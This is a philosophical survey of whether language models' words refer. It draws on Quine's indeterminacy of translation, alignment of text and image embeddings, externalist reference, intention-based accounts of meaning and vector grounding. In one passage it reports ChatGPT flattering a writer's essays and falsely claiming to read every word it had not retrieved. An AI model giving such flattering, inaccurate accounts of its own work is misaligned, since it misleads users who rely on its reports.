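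Søgaard adds that this works unless the colours lie at equal distances on a sphere. This is the same problem as with the equilateral triangle, but his exception is too narrow, because any symmetry leaves some colours interchangeable. Four colours at the corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle are not all equally far apart, yet the rectangle fits its copy in four ways. The radio avoids this problem because colours as people see them form an asymmetrical figure. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so exchanging the two would change their distances from white and black.

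Someone has also helped the radio by deciding that its task concerns colour words and giving it a colour sensor. Without that decision, a row of greys from dark to light might fit "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" as well as it fits any colour words. A wrong pairing like this would probably clash with other words if the radio had a large vocabulary and several senses, but four words and one row of greys are not enough to reveal it.

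Some evidence supports the first half of the story. Søgaard cites experiments in which models trained on text arranged colour terms in nearly the same way as people perceive them. Others found that larger models represent place names in a pattern closer to the map. But colour may be a hard case for learners without sight. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that people born blind learn a great deal about the appearance of animals from language. Their knowledge mostly agrees with that of sighted people, but they learn colour least well. So someone who has never seen colours can be an expert speaker and still fall short on the structure that the radio needs.

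### Words and photographs

Bender and Koller's second thought experiment was closer to present technology than the octopus. They imagined a system trained on English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They thought it could not answer a question such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. A program that could align the words with the photographs would have at least part of what they said was missing.

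Søgaard tested whether word vectors and image vectors have similar enough structures to be matched. The word vectors came from BERT-Large, a version of BERT trained on books and Wikipedia, and the image vectors came from ResNet152, a network trained to sort photographs. He computed a linear mapping from a few randomly chosen pairs of an image and its word, then tried it on other images. For example, one might fit the mapping with an apple and a banana, then check whether it places a picture of a lemon near "lemon". For 68% of the images, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates, whereas a random choice of 100 words would include it about 0.13% of the time. Larger language models gave better matches.

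This is strong evidence of similar structure, but the experiment was not radical translation, because the known pairs served as a small dictionary and removed any symmetries the structures might have had. Language had also influenced ResNet152, which was trained on photographs that people had sorted into named categories. And being among the nearest 100 is a loose standard, since "rabbit" could easily have "hare", "bunny" and "rabbits" as neighbours.

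In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match images with text without using any known pairs. For each category, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged the vectors of many photographs and, separately, the vectors of several written descriptions. They then gave a program only the similarities within each set, such as how close the vector for cats is to those for dogs and aeroplanes. The program had to find the pairing of image and text vectors that made the two tables of similarities agree best.

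Checking every possible match is practical only for small problems. Ten categories can be matched to ten words in about 3.6 million ways, and 30 categories to 30 words in about 2.7 × 10³² ways. Schnaus and colleagues note that even a leading commercial program fails on problems with fewer than 30 categories, so they developed a faster method. They applied it to 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets. In many cases it matched categories to words well above chance, and they used the result to build a program that names the contents of photographs without having seen any labelled ones.

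However, the matching depends heavily on which categories are chosen. Schnaus and colleagues found that an arbitrary selection might not produce a useful match, and devised a way to pick ones that probably would. Their program also received the photographs already sorted into categories, with only the names removed. A learner given unsorted pictures would have to decide what counts as one kind of thing.

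### Do models converge?

These experiments bear on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models represent the world more similarly as they and their training data grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind many appearances. If the hypothesis is true, larger models should be easier to align without a dictionary.

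Huh and colleagues found that larger language models agreed better with vision models about which items are close to one another. But the highest agreement in their main comparison of the two was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the shortfall from 1 was noise or a real difference.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a stronger version in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They conjectured that models trained on the same kind of data in the same way come to share enough structure for a program to learn to translate between their vectors without any matching pairs. In their study, two models each turned a different set of a million passages into vectors, one per passage, and a program called vec2vec learned to translate one model's vectors into the other's.

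Its training rewarded translated vectors that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, and vectors that returned to their starting point after translation in both directions. The second reward cannot establish a match by itself, because a program that swapped "rabbit" and "fox" in one direction could swap them back in the other. Jha and colleagues therefore also required translation to preserve the similarities between passages, which rules out every swap except those that leave the similarities unchanged or nearly unchanged.

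The tests of vec2vec used new passages from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, in batches of 8,192. Depending on the models, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other in the batch for 82% to 100% of the passages. For some pairs of models, the original vectors already matched nearly perfectly without translation, so those scores prove little. For other pairs, such as Granite and GTR, the untranslated vectors matched no better than chance, and vec2vec still got 99% right.

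Performance on tweets was also mostly high. Results were very uneven on medical records, which differ much more from the training passages. Vec2vec found the right record 60% of the time when translating from Granite to GTR, but only 1% of the time from GTR to a model called E5. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. A successor, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task.

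The success with familiar text is hard to explain unless the models share a good deal of structure. The results on medical records are evidence against a structure so universal that a mapping learned on one kind of text works on every kind, although the problem may lie partly in the mapping rather than the models. Both models in each pair also learned from human text, much of it presumably from the same sources, so they may agree without either having learned much about the world.

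Schnaus and colleagues say in a footnote that results also hold for networks with random weights. They apparently mean their finding that shuffling the correct pairs makes the two sets of similarities agree less. If so, some of the agreement between words and images exists before any learning. It may come from the photographs and descriptions themselves, since pictures of similar animals share colours and shapes, and descriptions of them share words. This doesn't prevent matching, but it means that a successful match need not show that two models have learned the same view of the world.

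People's meanings do not match perfectly either, so conversation evidently does not require an exact match. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin". Each person assumed that others shared their own meaning.

### The crossword with two solutions

Even an imperfect match may have no serious alternatives. Daniel Dennett argued this in an exchange of letters with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reported in *on the nature of purpose*, by asking how hard it would be to compose a crossword with two complete solutions. It can be done, but it takes great effort even for a small grid. Using everything people have ever said to produce two equally good versions of Google Translate that disagreed would be far harder. Dennett's rule, which *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013) calls the cryptographer's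 maxim, is that if you can find one solution to a puzzle, you have found the only one.

Cryptography makes the rule exact. The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), considered ciphers that replace each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! possible keys, or about 10²⁶·⁶. Most keys turn a given cryptogram into gibberish, because English is highly redundant. By Shannon's estimate, the redundancy is about 0.7 decimal digits per letter, so a wrong key has roughly a 10^(−0.7N) chance of turning N letters into readable English. The expected number of wrong keys that do so is then

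10^(26.6 − 0.7N).

This falls to 1 when N is 26.6/0.7, or about 38. Shannon called this length the unicity distance. He gave it as about 30 letters because he took the logarithm of 26! to be about 20. With 15 letters there are usually many possible solutions, and with 50 there is usually only one.

A similar calculation suggests why alignment can work. A thousand words have 1,000! possible one-to-one dictionaries, or about 10²⁵⁶⁸, but there are 499,500 distances between the words. To leave only one dictionary, each distance would have to rule out, on average, just 1.2% of those that remain. This estimate is optimistic because the distances are not independent of one another, but a large vocabulary still provides far more constraints than a triangle. Knight (2013), in *Decipherment*, accordingly recommends treating a foreign language as a code for English.

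Shannon's theory also shows when more text does not help. If a message is a random string in which all letters are equally likely, every key gives an equally plausible solution, however long the message is. Shannon also proved that some systems leave the codebreaker with several reasonable solutions no matter how much text there is. He assumed that the codebreaker knows roughly what to expect, such as ordinary English. For a message between Martian invaders, he wrote, any estimate of what was likely in advance would probably be too uncertain to mean anything. Quine's linguist lives in the same world as the speaker and has good reason to expect remarks about food, weather and animals. A program that aligns two languages relies on a similar assumption, that the languages have similar shapes.

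Dennett's argument is persuasive against the rival translation manuals that Quine described but never produced. If such manuals had to arise by chance, the crossword suggests that we should not expect to find any. Dennett did not think this refuted Quine in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in his view, two interpretations could still tie for best, and there would then be no further fact about which was true. He thought such a tie was unlikely enough to ignore.

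Dennett's odds apply to rivals that must survive each new test by luck, but the rivals in the gavagai example do not arise by chance. The translator who adjusts "same", "white" and "ear" to suit "undetached rabbit part" is trying to build, by rule, a rival that more evidence of the same kind cannot rule out. Similarly, if two symbols in a crossword can change places throughout without violating any clue, adding more clues of the same kind will never make the solution unique.

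### Rabbits, storms and rabbit parts

Alignment weakens Bender and Koller's case considerably. A learner with the messages from the cable and a separate collection of photographs could, in favourable conditions, match "gavagai" with pictures of rabbits and another word with pictures of storms, without ever observing the circumstances in which anyone said either word. It could then pick out a rabbit when asked, which Bender and Koller said the octopus could not do. But it would need the photographs, so it would not have learned this from text alone.

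The model would also have to carry out the alignment itself. Søgaard takes the similarity of structure as evidence that text-trained models can learn what words refer to. But a similarity that only a researcher has noticed doesn't help a model that has no images to compare with its words. In the same way, a person can't use even a perfect street plan to find the station without connecting the plan to the city. Whether the model's words already refer to rabbits before anyone aligns them with images depends on whether reference requires more than a matching structure.

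Suppose the learner does match "gavagai" to photographs of rabbits. Each photograph also shows undetached rabbit parts, and the program computes its vector from the pixels, which are the same under either description. In the experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, people had sorted the photographs beforehand, so they, not the program, had decided to treat the animal as one item.

One could try to improve the matching by cutting each photograph into regions and computing a vector for each. "Ear" might then match the regions that show ears and "rabbit" those that show whole animals, which would separate the two words. But this would not refute a translator who says that "gavagai" is true of each undetached part of the animal in the region, and who has adjusted the translation of the rest of the language to fit. That translator accepts the same match between words and regions, and disagrees only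 about what in the region the word is true of.

Reading "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" is therefore harder to rule out than the wrong matches of an equilateral triangle. Turning the triangle gives at least one word a different partner, so one known pair can reveal the mistake. The rabbit-part reading leaves every word with the same pictures and every distance unchanged, so a program that searches all possible matches will not find it among them. A linguist looking at the rabbit cannot tell the two readings apart either.

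## The name "Peano": reference inherited from other speakers

The linguist, the octopus and the alignment program all have to work out what a word refers to. Many philosophers think ordinary speakers rarely have to. According to externalism about reference, what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's mind, especially the word's history, and the speaker need not know those facts. If externalists are right, a word's history may settle what it refers to even when the learner's evidence does not. The gavagai argument would then show what a learner cannot find out, but not that the learner's words fail to refer.

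### One false sentence about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, introduce externalism with a logic student called Luke. He first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano from an article that consists of one sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The article is wrong, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. (His theorem is, roughly, that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can prove every truth of arithmetic.)

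Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would say his message is about Peano and is false. But if a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, "Peano" would refer to Gödel here, and the message would be true. Luke may also assume that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but he would be talking about the same man even if they didn't.

Saul Kripke, who devised the "quus" example, explained such cases by a chain of uses. Someone gives a person a name, and each later speaker learns it from an earlier one. The chain behind Luke's message leads back through the article to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen call this account an idealisation, since the real origins of words can be diffuse and complicated.

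In 1975, Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of words like "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids people on each planet have used it for. Putnam also considered people who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this person uses it. Part of Putnam's explanation was that ordinary speakers defer to experts.

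Before the discovery of chemistry, Earth and Twin Earth could produce exactly the same texts, and a model trained on Earth's texts could be identical to one trained on Twin Earth's. If the models inherit reference from their texts, "water" refers to H₂O in the Earth model's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth model's.

### What a model could inherit

Luke has never met Peano, and neither has a language model. Mandelkern and Linzen use this comparison against the claim that a model's words cannot refer because the model has only strings of symbols to learn from. They agree that the shape of a string does not determine its reference. If ants wandering through sand happened to trace Luke's sentence, their trail would not be about anyone. But the strings in a model's training text come from people who used them to refer. The argument has three premises:

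1. A name refers to whatever its history in the speaker's linguistic community leads back to, whatever the speaker believes or has experienced.
2. In the community that wrote the training text, the history of "Peano" leads back to Peano.
3. A model trained on that text belongs to the community in the relevant sense.

It follows that "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen consider the third premise the crucial one and do not claim to have proved it. They support it by noting that chatbots, unlike ants, converse in ordinary ways. Someone might object that members of a community must also draw the usual inferences from a word, for example that an elm is a tree. They reply that connections between words are what language models are best placed to learn.

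A more serious objection is that a speaker has to intend to refer. Luke's case shows that the intention can't be to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. It could be an implicit intention to use the name as the speaker's community does, which children presumably have even though they can't explain it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention too.

They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably accept that Izzy is referring to Peano. The example supports the view that isolation from the world does not prevent reference, but it supports the third premise less strongly.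 Izzy is a person with wishes of his own, so a critic can accept that he refers while denying that a model does.

This argument is compatible with part of what Bender and Koller said about the octopus. They asked whether the octopus could learn what "coconut" refers to, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer to anything. The octopus might use "coconut" to refer to coconuts and still be unable to pick one out.

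### Water and oxygen

Kripke himself thought reference required more than a chain of uses. He wrote that someone who learns a name must also "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person they heard it from. If you hear about Napoleon and give his name to your pet aardvark, a chain of causes connects your use of the name to the emperor, but you are using it to refer to the aardvark.

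In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag concludes that Kripke's theory does not support the idea that history alone gives a name its reference. An explicitly Kripkean argument for reference in language models, such as Steffen Koch's, therefore has to show either that a model can meet Kripke's condition or that the condition is unnecessary.

Ostertag also argues that a word's history does not by itself fully explain what the word refers to. To explain why a word refers to one thing and not another, one has to cite a difference between the two. The history of "water" on Earth involves H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why the word does not refer to XYZ. But every sample of water contains oxygen, so that history also involves oxygen and cannot by itself explain why "water" does not refer to oxygen.

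One could answer that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply the word "water" only to pure samples of H₂O. Ostertag replies that chemists' usage varies. A chemist who asks for water to keep a reaction warm wants something different from one studying the effects of isotopes. To say which use the rest of us defer to, one would have to mention what speakers have in mind, which the appeal to history was meant to avoid.

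He is right that a thing's involvement in a word's history is not enough to make it the referent. But oxygen is easier to rule out than Quine's undetached rabbit parts, because it also occurs apart from water. Chemists may disagree about how pure water has to be, but they don't call a cylinder of oxygen "water", and that is part of the word's history too.

Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other speakers. He doubts that either condition holds.

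### "Democracy", "here" and "lessness"

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument from history covers only a narrow class of words. They think that the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead only to concepts, even if the history of "Peano" may lead to a man. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and it is unclear where a language model is. Models also divide text into units that are not always words. One program splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of its own as an English word.

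Their deeper objection is that people, rather than words, refer to things. On their internalist view, the speaker's mind, including their concepts and intentions, determines reference. Luke's message and the ants' trail consist of the same marks, and one seems to refer only because of what the reader assumes about where the marks came from. This objection depends on the premise that reference requires mental structures that current models lack.

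Restricting the argument to names and words for kinds of things seems fair, although "rabbit" is still one of those words. The point about "lessness" is less persuasive. A printer who sets "Peano" from five pieces of type does not break the name's connection with Peano, and a model that stores a word in two pieces need not break the word's connection with what it refers to.

Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. They find it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow even if this model wrote fluently about historical figures. Externalists can agree, because the trails have no history of reference for the model to inherit, so the example does not favour internalism over externalism.

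Even so, Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to call a chatbot's statements true or false. They suggest that a chatbot's summary of research on electrons can be about electrons, even though neither the chatbot nor its words refer to them. For someone who only wants to check the summary, this view comes close to what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted.

### Sita and the bat

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from the premises that a string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced it had the right kind of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

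To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal.

They extend this to all words, since any string could have had a different meaning in some other language. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines whether she is speaking British English, in which a boot can be part of a car, or Canadian English, in which it is footwear. Such intentions can be implicit. For Sita to mean the animal by "bat", it is enough that her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the equipment, leads her to say the word.

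To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model gives the string "bat" the same number whichever meaning it has. They add that training rewards the model for predicting pieces of text, and that it chooses the next piece partly at random. People find the output meaningful because they treat it as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning".

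The point about the number is correct, but it applies only to the model's first step. Later steps give "bat" one vector in a sentence about caves and a different one in a sentence about cricket. If an implicit intention is a matter of which internal representation leads to the word, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain why these vectors do not qualify.

They also argue that one could interpret a model's vectors in infinitely many ways. But proxy functions raise the same difficulty for people's concepts. Anyone who thinks something settles what Sita's concept of a bat stands for has to say what that thing is before claiming that a model lacks it.

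### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they deny that meaning requires such intentions, even in people. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". The contestant loses the point because "rats" still means rats, so the sentence is meaningful but false. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it by mistake to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

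Stone and Stojnić's account relies on psychologists' models of speech. When someone is about to speak, several related words in their mental vocabulary become active, and they usually say the most active one. On this account, that selection determines which word the speaker has used, and the word's history and conventions determine what it means. English has two words "racket", one for a noise and one for sports equipment, with separate histories. The aardvark's name is likewise a new word with the same spelling as the emperor's.

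They argue that language models also learn words from text and choose among them, and they cite strong evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses. A model can produce something that falls under a convention without taking part in that convention, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

Stone and Stojnić can agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about Sita, since she selected the word for the animal, so her case doesn't show which view is right. The quiz contestant is a better test, because the intention and the selected word differ, and the meaning seems to follow the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that conventions also limit what a speaker can mean, which they already accept. They then need to explain why conventions can give a word its meaning when the speaker's intention misfires, but not when there is no intention.

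Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", they hold that "him" refers to Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what happened to Stanley on two occasions. On their account, these readings have different structures, each with a fixed meaning. If a chatbot writes the sentence, something other than an intention has to determine which structure it has produced. They would presumably appeal to the process that generated the sentence, but they don't show how to tell the two structures apart.

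### Meaningful words from a system that may not understand them

Stone and Stojnić set aside the question of whether a chatbot means what its sentences mean. They discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT for help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. It praised her work and told her it was reading every word, although it had not retrieved the texts. We must give that statement its ordinary meaning to call it false, but we can do so without supposing that ChatGPT understood it.

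A photocopy of a biography is also meaningful, and nobody thinks the photocopier understands it. Even Luke, who understands English, knows too little about Peano to tell him from Gödel. If reference is as easy as externalists say, the fact that a word refers is very weak evidence that its producer understands it. Bender and Koller could therefore be right that a text-trained model does not understand language, even if its sentences are meaningful. For the same reason, even if the inheritance argument succeeded, it would not show that a model has grasped anything about rabbits.

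### Marion Starlight

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald examine the view that language models, like libraries, only pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. They use the photocopier as a model case. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page fell into the photocopier by accident. But language models also write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald ask how a new sentence could get its meaning from old ones.

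Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another name from its data. If it turns a sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. A program that picks every word at random would form a sentence only by fluke. They judge that such a sentence would mean nothing as a whole, even though its individual words may keep their meanings. In their view, current models are more like the first program, because they mostly produce intelligible text when trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

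Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a language, English*, that has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on the same text in English* would have the same parameters and output. As with permuted interpretations, this shows that nothing in the model distinguishes the two languages. But a photocopier would also make the same copies for speakers of either language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original. If a model's meanings come from its sources, they should differ when the sources differ in meaning, even if the machine is the same.

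Names that a model makes up are harder cases because they have no earlier use to inherit a reference from. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. In a second task, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names the things in it, so the objects are new too.

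Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give such names their reference:

- The designers might intend whatever the model writes to have its usual meaning, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to indicate a temperature. But one team could build a model to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another could build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second produced meaningful text.
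- The people who rated answers during training might have tied the model's words to the world. But models without this training also produce apparently meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could do the naming task well enough.
- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a randomly generated prompt could happen to contain the same request, with no user behind it.
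- The readers might give the name its reference by interpreting it. But if a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" before wet weather, people could learn something from it, and the sound would still not be the English word.

Stone and Stojnić add a reason to doubt the first answer. The designers of a train station's display decide how it turns information about trains into sentences, so we can trace each sentence's meaning to them. But when ChatGPT wrote "those pieces", apparently referring to Guinzburg's essays, no designer had decided that it should refer to the essays or how it should do so.

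Lederman and Mahowald find it easier to explain the new names if models have intentions of their own. According to interpretationism, a kind of view Dennett held, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Someone's wish for coffee helps predict that they will buy a cup, and that after several cups they won't want another. Supposing that an apple "wishes" to fall doesn't help, because gravity already predicts its behaviour better. Some of a model's behaviour is easier to predict by supposing that it has beliefs and aims than by calculating the next word. This solution depends on interpretationism being true, which many philosophers dispute, but it does not require the model to be conscious.

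Stone and Stojnić see no need for intentions here either. Suppose a friend plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, another figure of the French Revolution, but misremembers history and gives the same description. Stone and Stojnić hold that the text is still about Robespierre. This suggests a way to extend the inheritance argument. A new name can get its reference from the words around it, such as "the Committee of Public Safety", which already have histories. This is consistent with Luke's case, where the description did not matter because "Peano" already had its own history.

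### Grounding without perception

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look for meaning in the model's internal states as well as its output. They start from a puzzle the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to anything in the world. A language model seems to be in the same position, with vectors in place of entries.

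Adding pictures may not help, because if a system connects the word "dog" to an internal image of a dog, we still have to explain what makes the image represent dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish connections between representations from referential grounding, which connects a representation to the world. They think only referential grounding solves the problem, and that neither perception nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it.

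The version of their paper published in 2026 gives two conditions. The internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, training might preserve an internal state because the information it carries about the world improves the model's answers. The information can reach the model through text, since what people write depends partly on what they have observed.

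Whether a model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano depends on what training selects for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it selects only for predicting pieces of text. In their 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasised training on human feedback, which can make facts about the world affect training more directly. A rater who rejects the claim that Peano proved incompleteness does so because of a fact about Peano, not because of which words usually occur together. But raters also reward answers that merely sound right, so it is unclear how much of a model's training selects for information about the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

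### The rabbit at the end of the chain

Even if a model does inherit the history of "rabbit", the chain of uses leads back to people who saw undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages whenever they saw rabbits. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discussed this difficulty as the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as". The problem is to explain what made it true that the first speakers named the thing before them as a rabbit, and not as an animal, a part or a stage. Proper names raise the same problem, because whoever named the baby Peano was also looking at part of him and at one stage of his life.

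The history of the word, like the linguist's questions, can rule out candidates such as "animal" or "storm", but not rabbit parts or rabbit stages, because these were present whenever a rabbit was.

An internal state's function doesn't settle what it refers to either. If training preserves a state because it carries information about rabbits, that state carries the same information about undetached rabbit parts. Rewarding the model for counting rabbits correctly would not rule out the second interpretation, because a translator can adjust the translation of the counting words too.

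The first speakers' intentions look more promising, because thinking of what they saw as a whole animal could have made "rabbit" refer to whole animals. But this solution assumes that their thought was itself about whole animals, and Quine's translator can reinterpret thoughts as well as words. To resist this, one has to hold that thoughts have definite objects even when no behaviour reveals them, or appeal to natural candidates for reference, though Lewis himself admits that rabbits are barely more natural candidates than their parts.

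Even if people have thoughts that distinguish rabbits from rabbit parts and models don't, this would not change what an inherited word refers to. If the first speakers' thoughts made "rabbit" refer to rabbits, everyone who borrows the word inherits that reference, including children and any models that meet the conditions for borrowing. If nothing made the word refer to rabbits rather than their parts, children and models both inherit a word with no definite reference. Critics can still deny that models can borrow words, but they need a reason unrelated to the choice between rabbits and rabbit parts.

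New names are an exception, because whoever introduces one cannot borrow its reference from other speakers. Suppose a model draws a rooster out of keyboard characters and writes, "Ted is the rooster." The existing word "rooster" may be enough to make "Ted" name the whole figure rather than its beak, but only to the extent that "rooster" itself has a definite reference. If the model wrote only "Call this one Ted", there would be no such word to determine what "Ted" names. A person who said this could appeal to what they had in mind, but whether a model has anything comparable depends on what happens inside it.

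## Looking inside the speaker

Anyone who runs a language model can copy every number it computes between receiving a prompt and printing a reply, change any of those numbers and run the model again. Quine's linguist could only ask questions and watch. If the linguist's difficulty was a lack of evidence, a model's words should be much easier to interpret than a stranger's.

### The whole truth about nature

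Chomsky objected that translation is underdetermined only in the way that every science is. If he was right, further evidence from inside the speaker might show which of two rival translations is correct.

Quine replied that even "the whole truth about nature" would not settle how to translate a speaker. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reply rests on physicalism, the view that nothing in the world changes without some physical change. For example, the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas fixes how hot it is. If there are facts about meaning, physical facts should fix them in the same way. So if two linguists accepted the same complete theory of nature and could still translate a speaker in incompatible ways, there would be no further fact for either to be wrong about.

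But a complete theory of nature would describe the speaker's brain. Quine therefore needed a reason to think that facts about the brain would also be compatible with more than one translation.

### Two theories of space

Quine came to think that his readers paid too much attention to the gavagai example. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) gave what he considered the real ground for his thesis. He called this argument pressing "from above" because it starts with theoretical science and works down towards everyday talk.

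The argument requires two theories that contradict each other but agree about everything anyone could observe. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) discusses an example from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In theory A, space is infinite and bodies keep their size as they move. In theory B, space is a finite ball with a centre, and everything shrinks as it approaches the edge.

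Suppose, to simplify, that the edge is 2 metres from the centre. A walker starts at the centre with a 1-metre stride, and each later stride is half as long as the one before. After n strides the walker has covered 2 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ metres, which is about 1.998 metres after ten strides and never reaches 2. The walker's tape measure shrinks too, so it measures every stride as 1 metre. The walker would observe exactly the same things in an infinite space where nothing shrinks.

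Quine's argument then runs as follows:

1. A translator accepts theory A. Even a list of every true observation report, including reports about places where nobody was looking, would not decide between A and B.
2. The translator matches a foreign physicist's observation sentences with English ones that have the same stimulus meaning.
3. The physicist's theoretical sentences, such as those about the shape of space, have no such match. The translator has to guess which words correspond, and the main check on the guesses is that the translated theory implies the right observation sentences.
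4. A and B imply the same observation sentences. The translator can therefore interpret the physicist as believing A or as believing B.
5. New data would not help, because both theories predict the same data. Asking the physicist whether space has a centre would not help either, because the question has to be in the physicist's language, and each translation interprets the question and the answer in its own way.
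6. There is no further fact about which theory the physicist believes.

Quine accepted that one translation might be simpler than the other. Both might also be so clumsy that the translator would do better to credit the physicist with some third theory, or with none. His conclusion applies when both work about equally well, though they are awkward in different places. The translator would then keep whichever one they happened to find first.

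The more of science that observation leaves unsettled, the further the indeterminacy extends. Someone who thinks observation leaves only the most speculative physics unsettled has to accept indeterminacy only there. Quine thought the indeterminacy extended to ordinary statements about ordinary bodies.

Bostrom raises three objections. First, one can deny that A and B conflict and treat them as one theory in two vocabularies. Second, the two theories may differ in structure, and the physicist's formulation may show which structure a theory has. Third, psychological evidence may favour one belief over the other. For example, a physicist who believes B may work out how far each object is from the centre, which a believer in A has no reason to do. Finding a record of those distances in the physicist's brain, or in a computer that did physics, would be some evidence for B.

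The British philosopher Robert Kirk attacked step 6 in 1986. According to the encyclopedia, he objected that Quine faces a dilemma. If a correct translation only has to match observation sentences, and many translations match them, then translation is already indeterminate and the theories of space add nothing to the argument. The argument from above would then presuppose the conclusion of the argument from rabbits. If a correct translation has to do more than match observation sentences, steps 1 to 5 show only that the translator lacks evidence, as Chomsky had said.

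Kirk seems right that everything depends on which facts count. In 1970, whether facts about a human speaker's brain counted made little practical difference, because nobody could have collected enough of them to help a translator. Researchers already have the internal facts about a language model, so they must decide whether those facts are relevant.

### Why Quine thought a scan would not help

Quine rejected the suggestion that brain science might settle what a speaker believes. "The problem is not one of hidden facts," he wrote. He thought it reasonable to expect a physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but saw no reason to expect one behind every distinction that people can phrase in ordinary talk about minds. His warning is fair, but we would have to look inside the speaker to learn which distinctions have no mechanism behind them.

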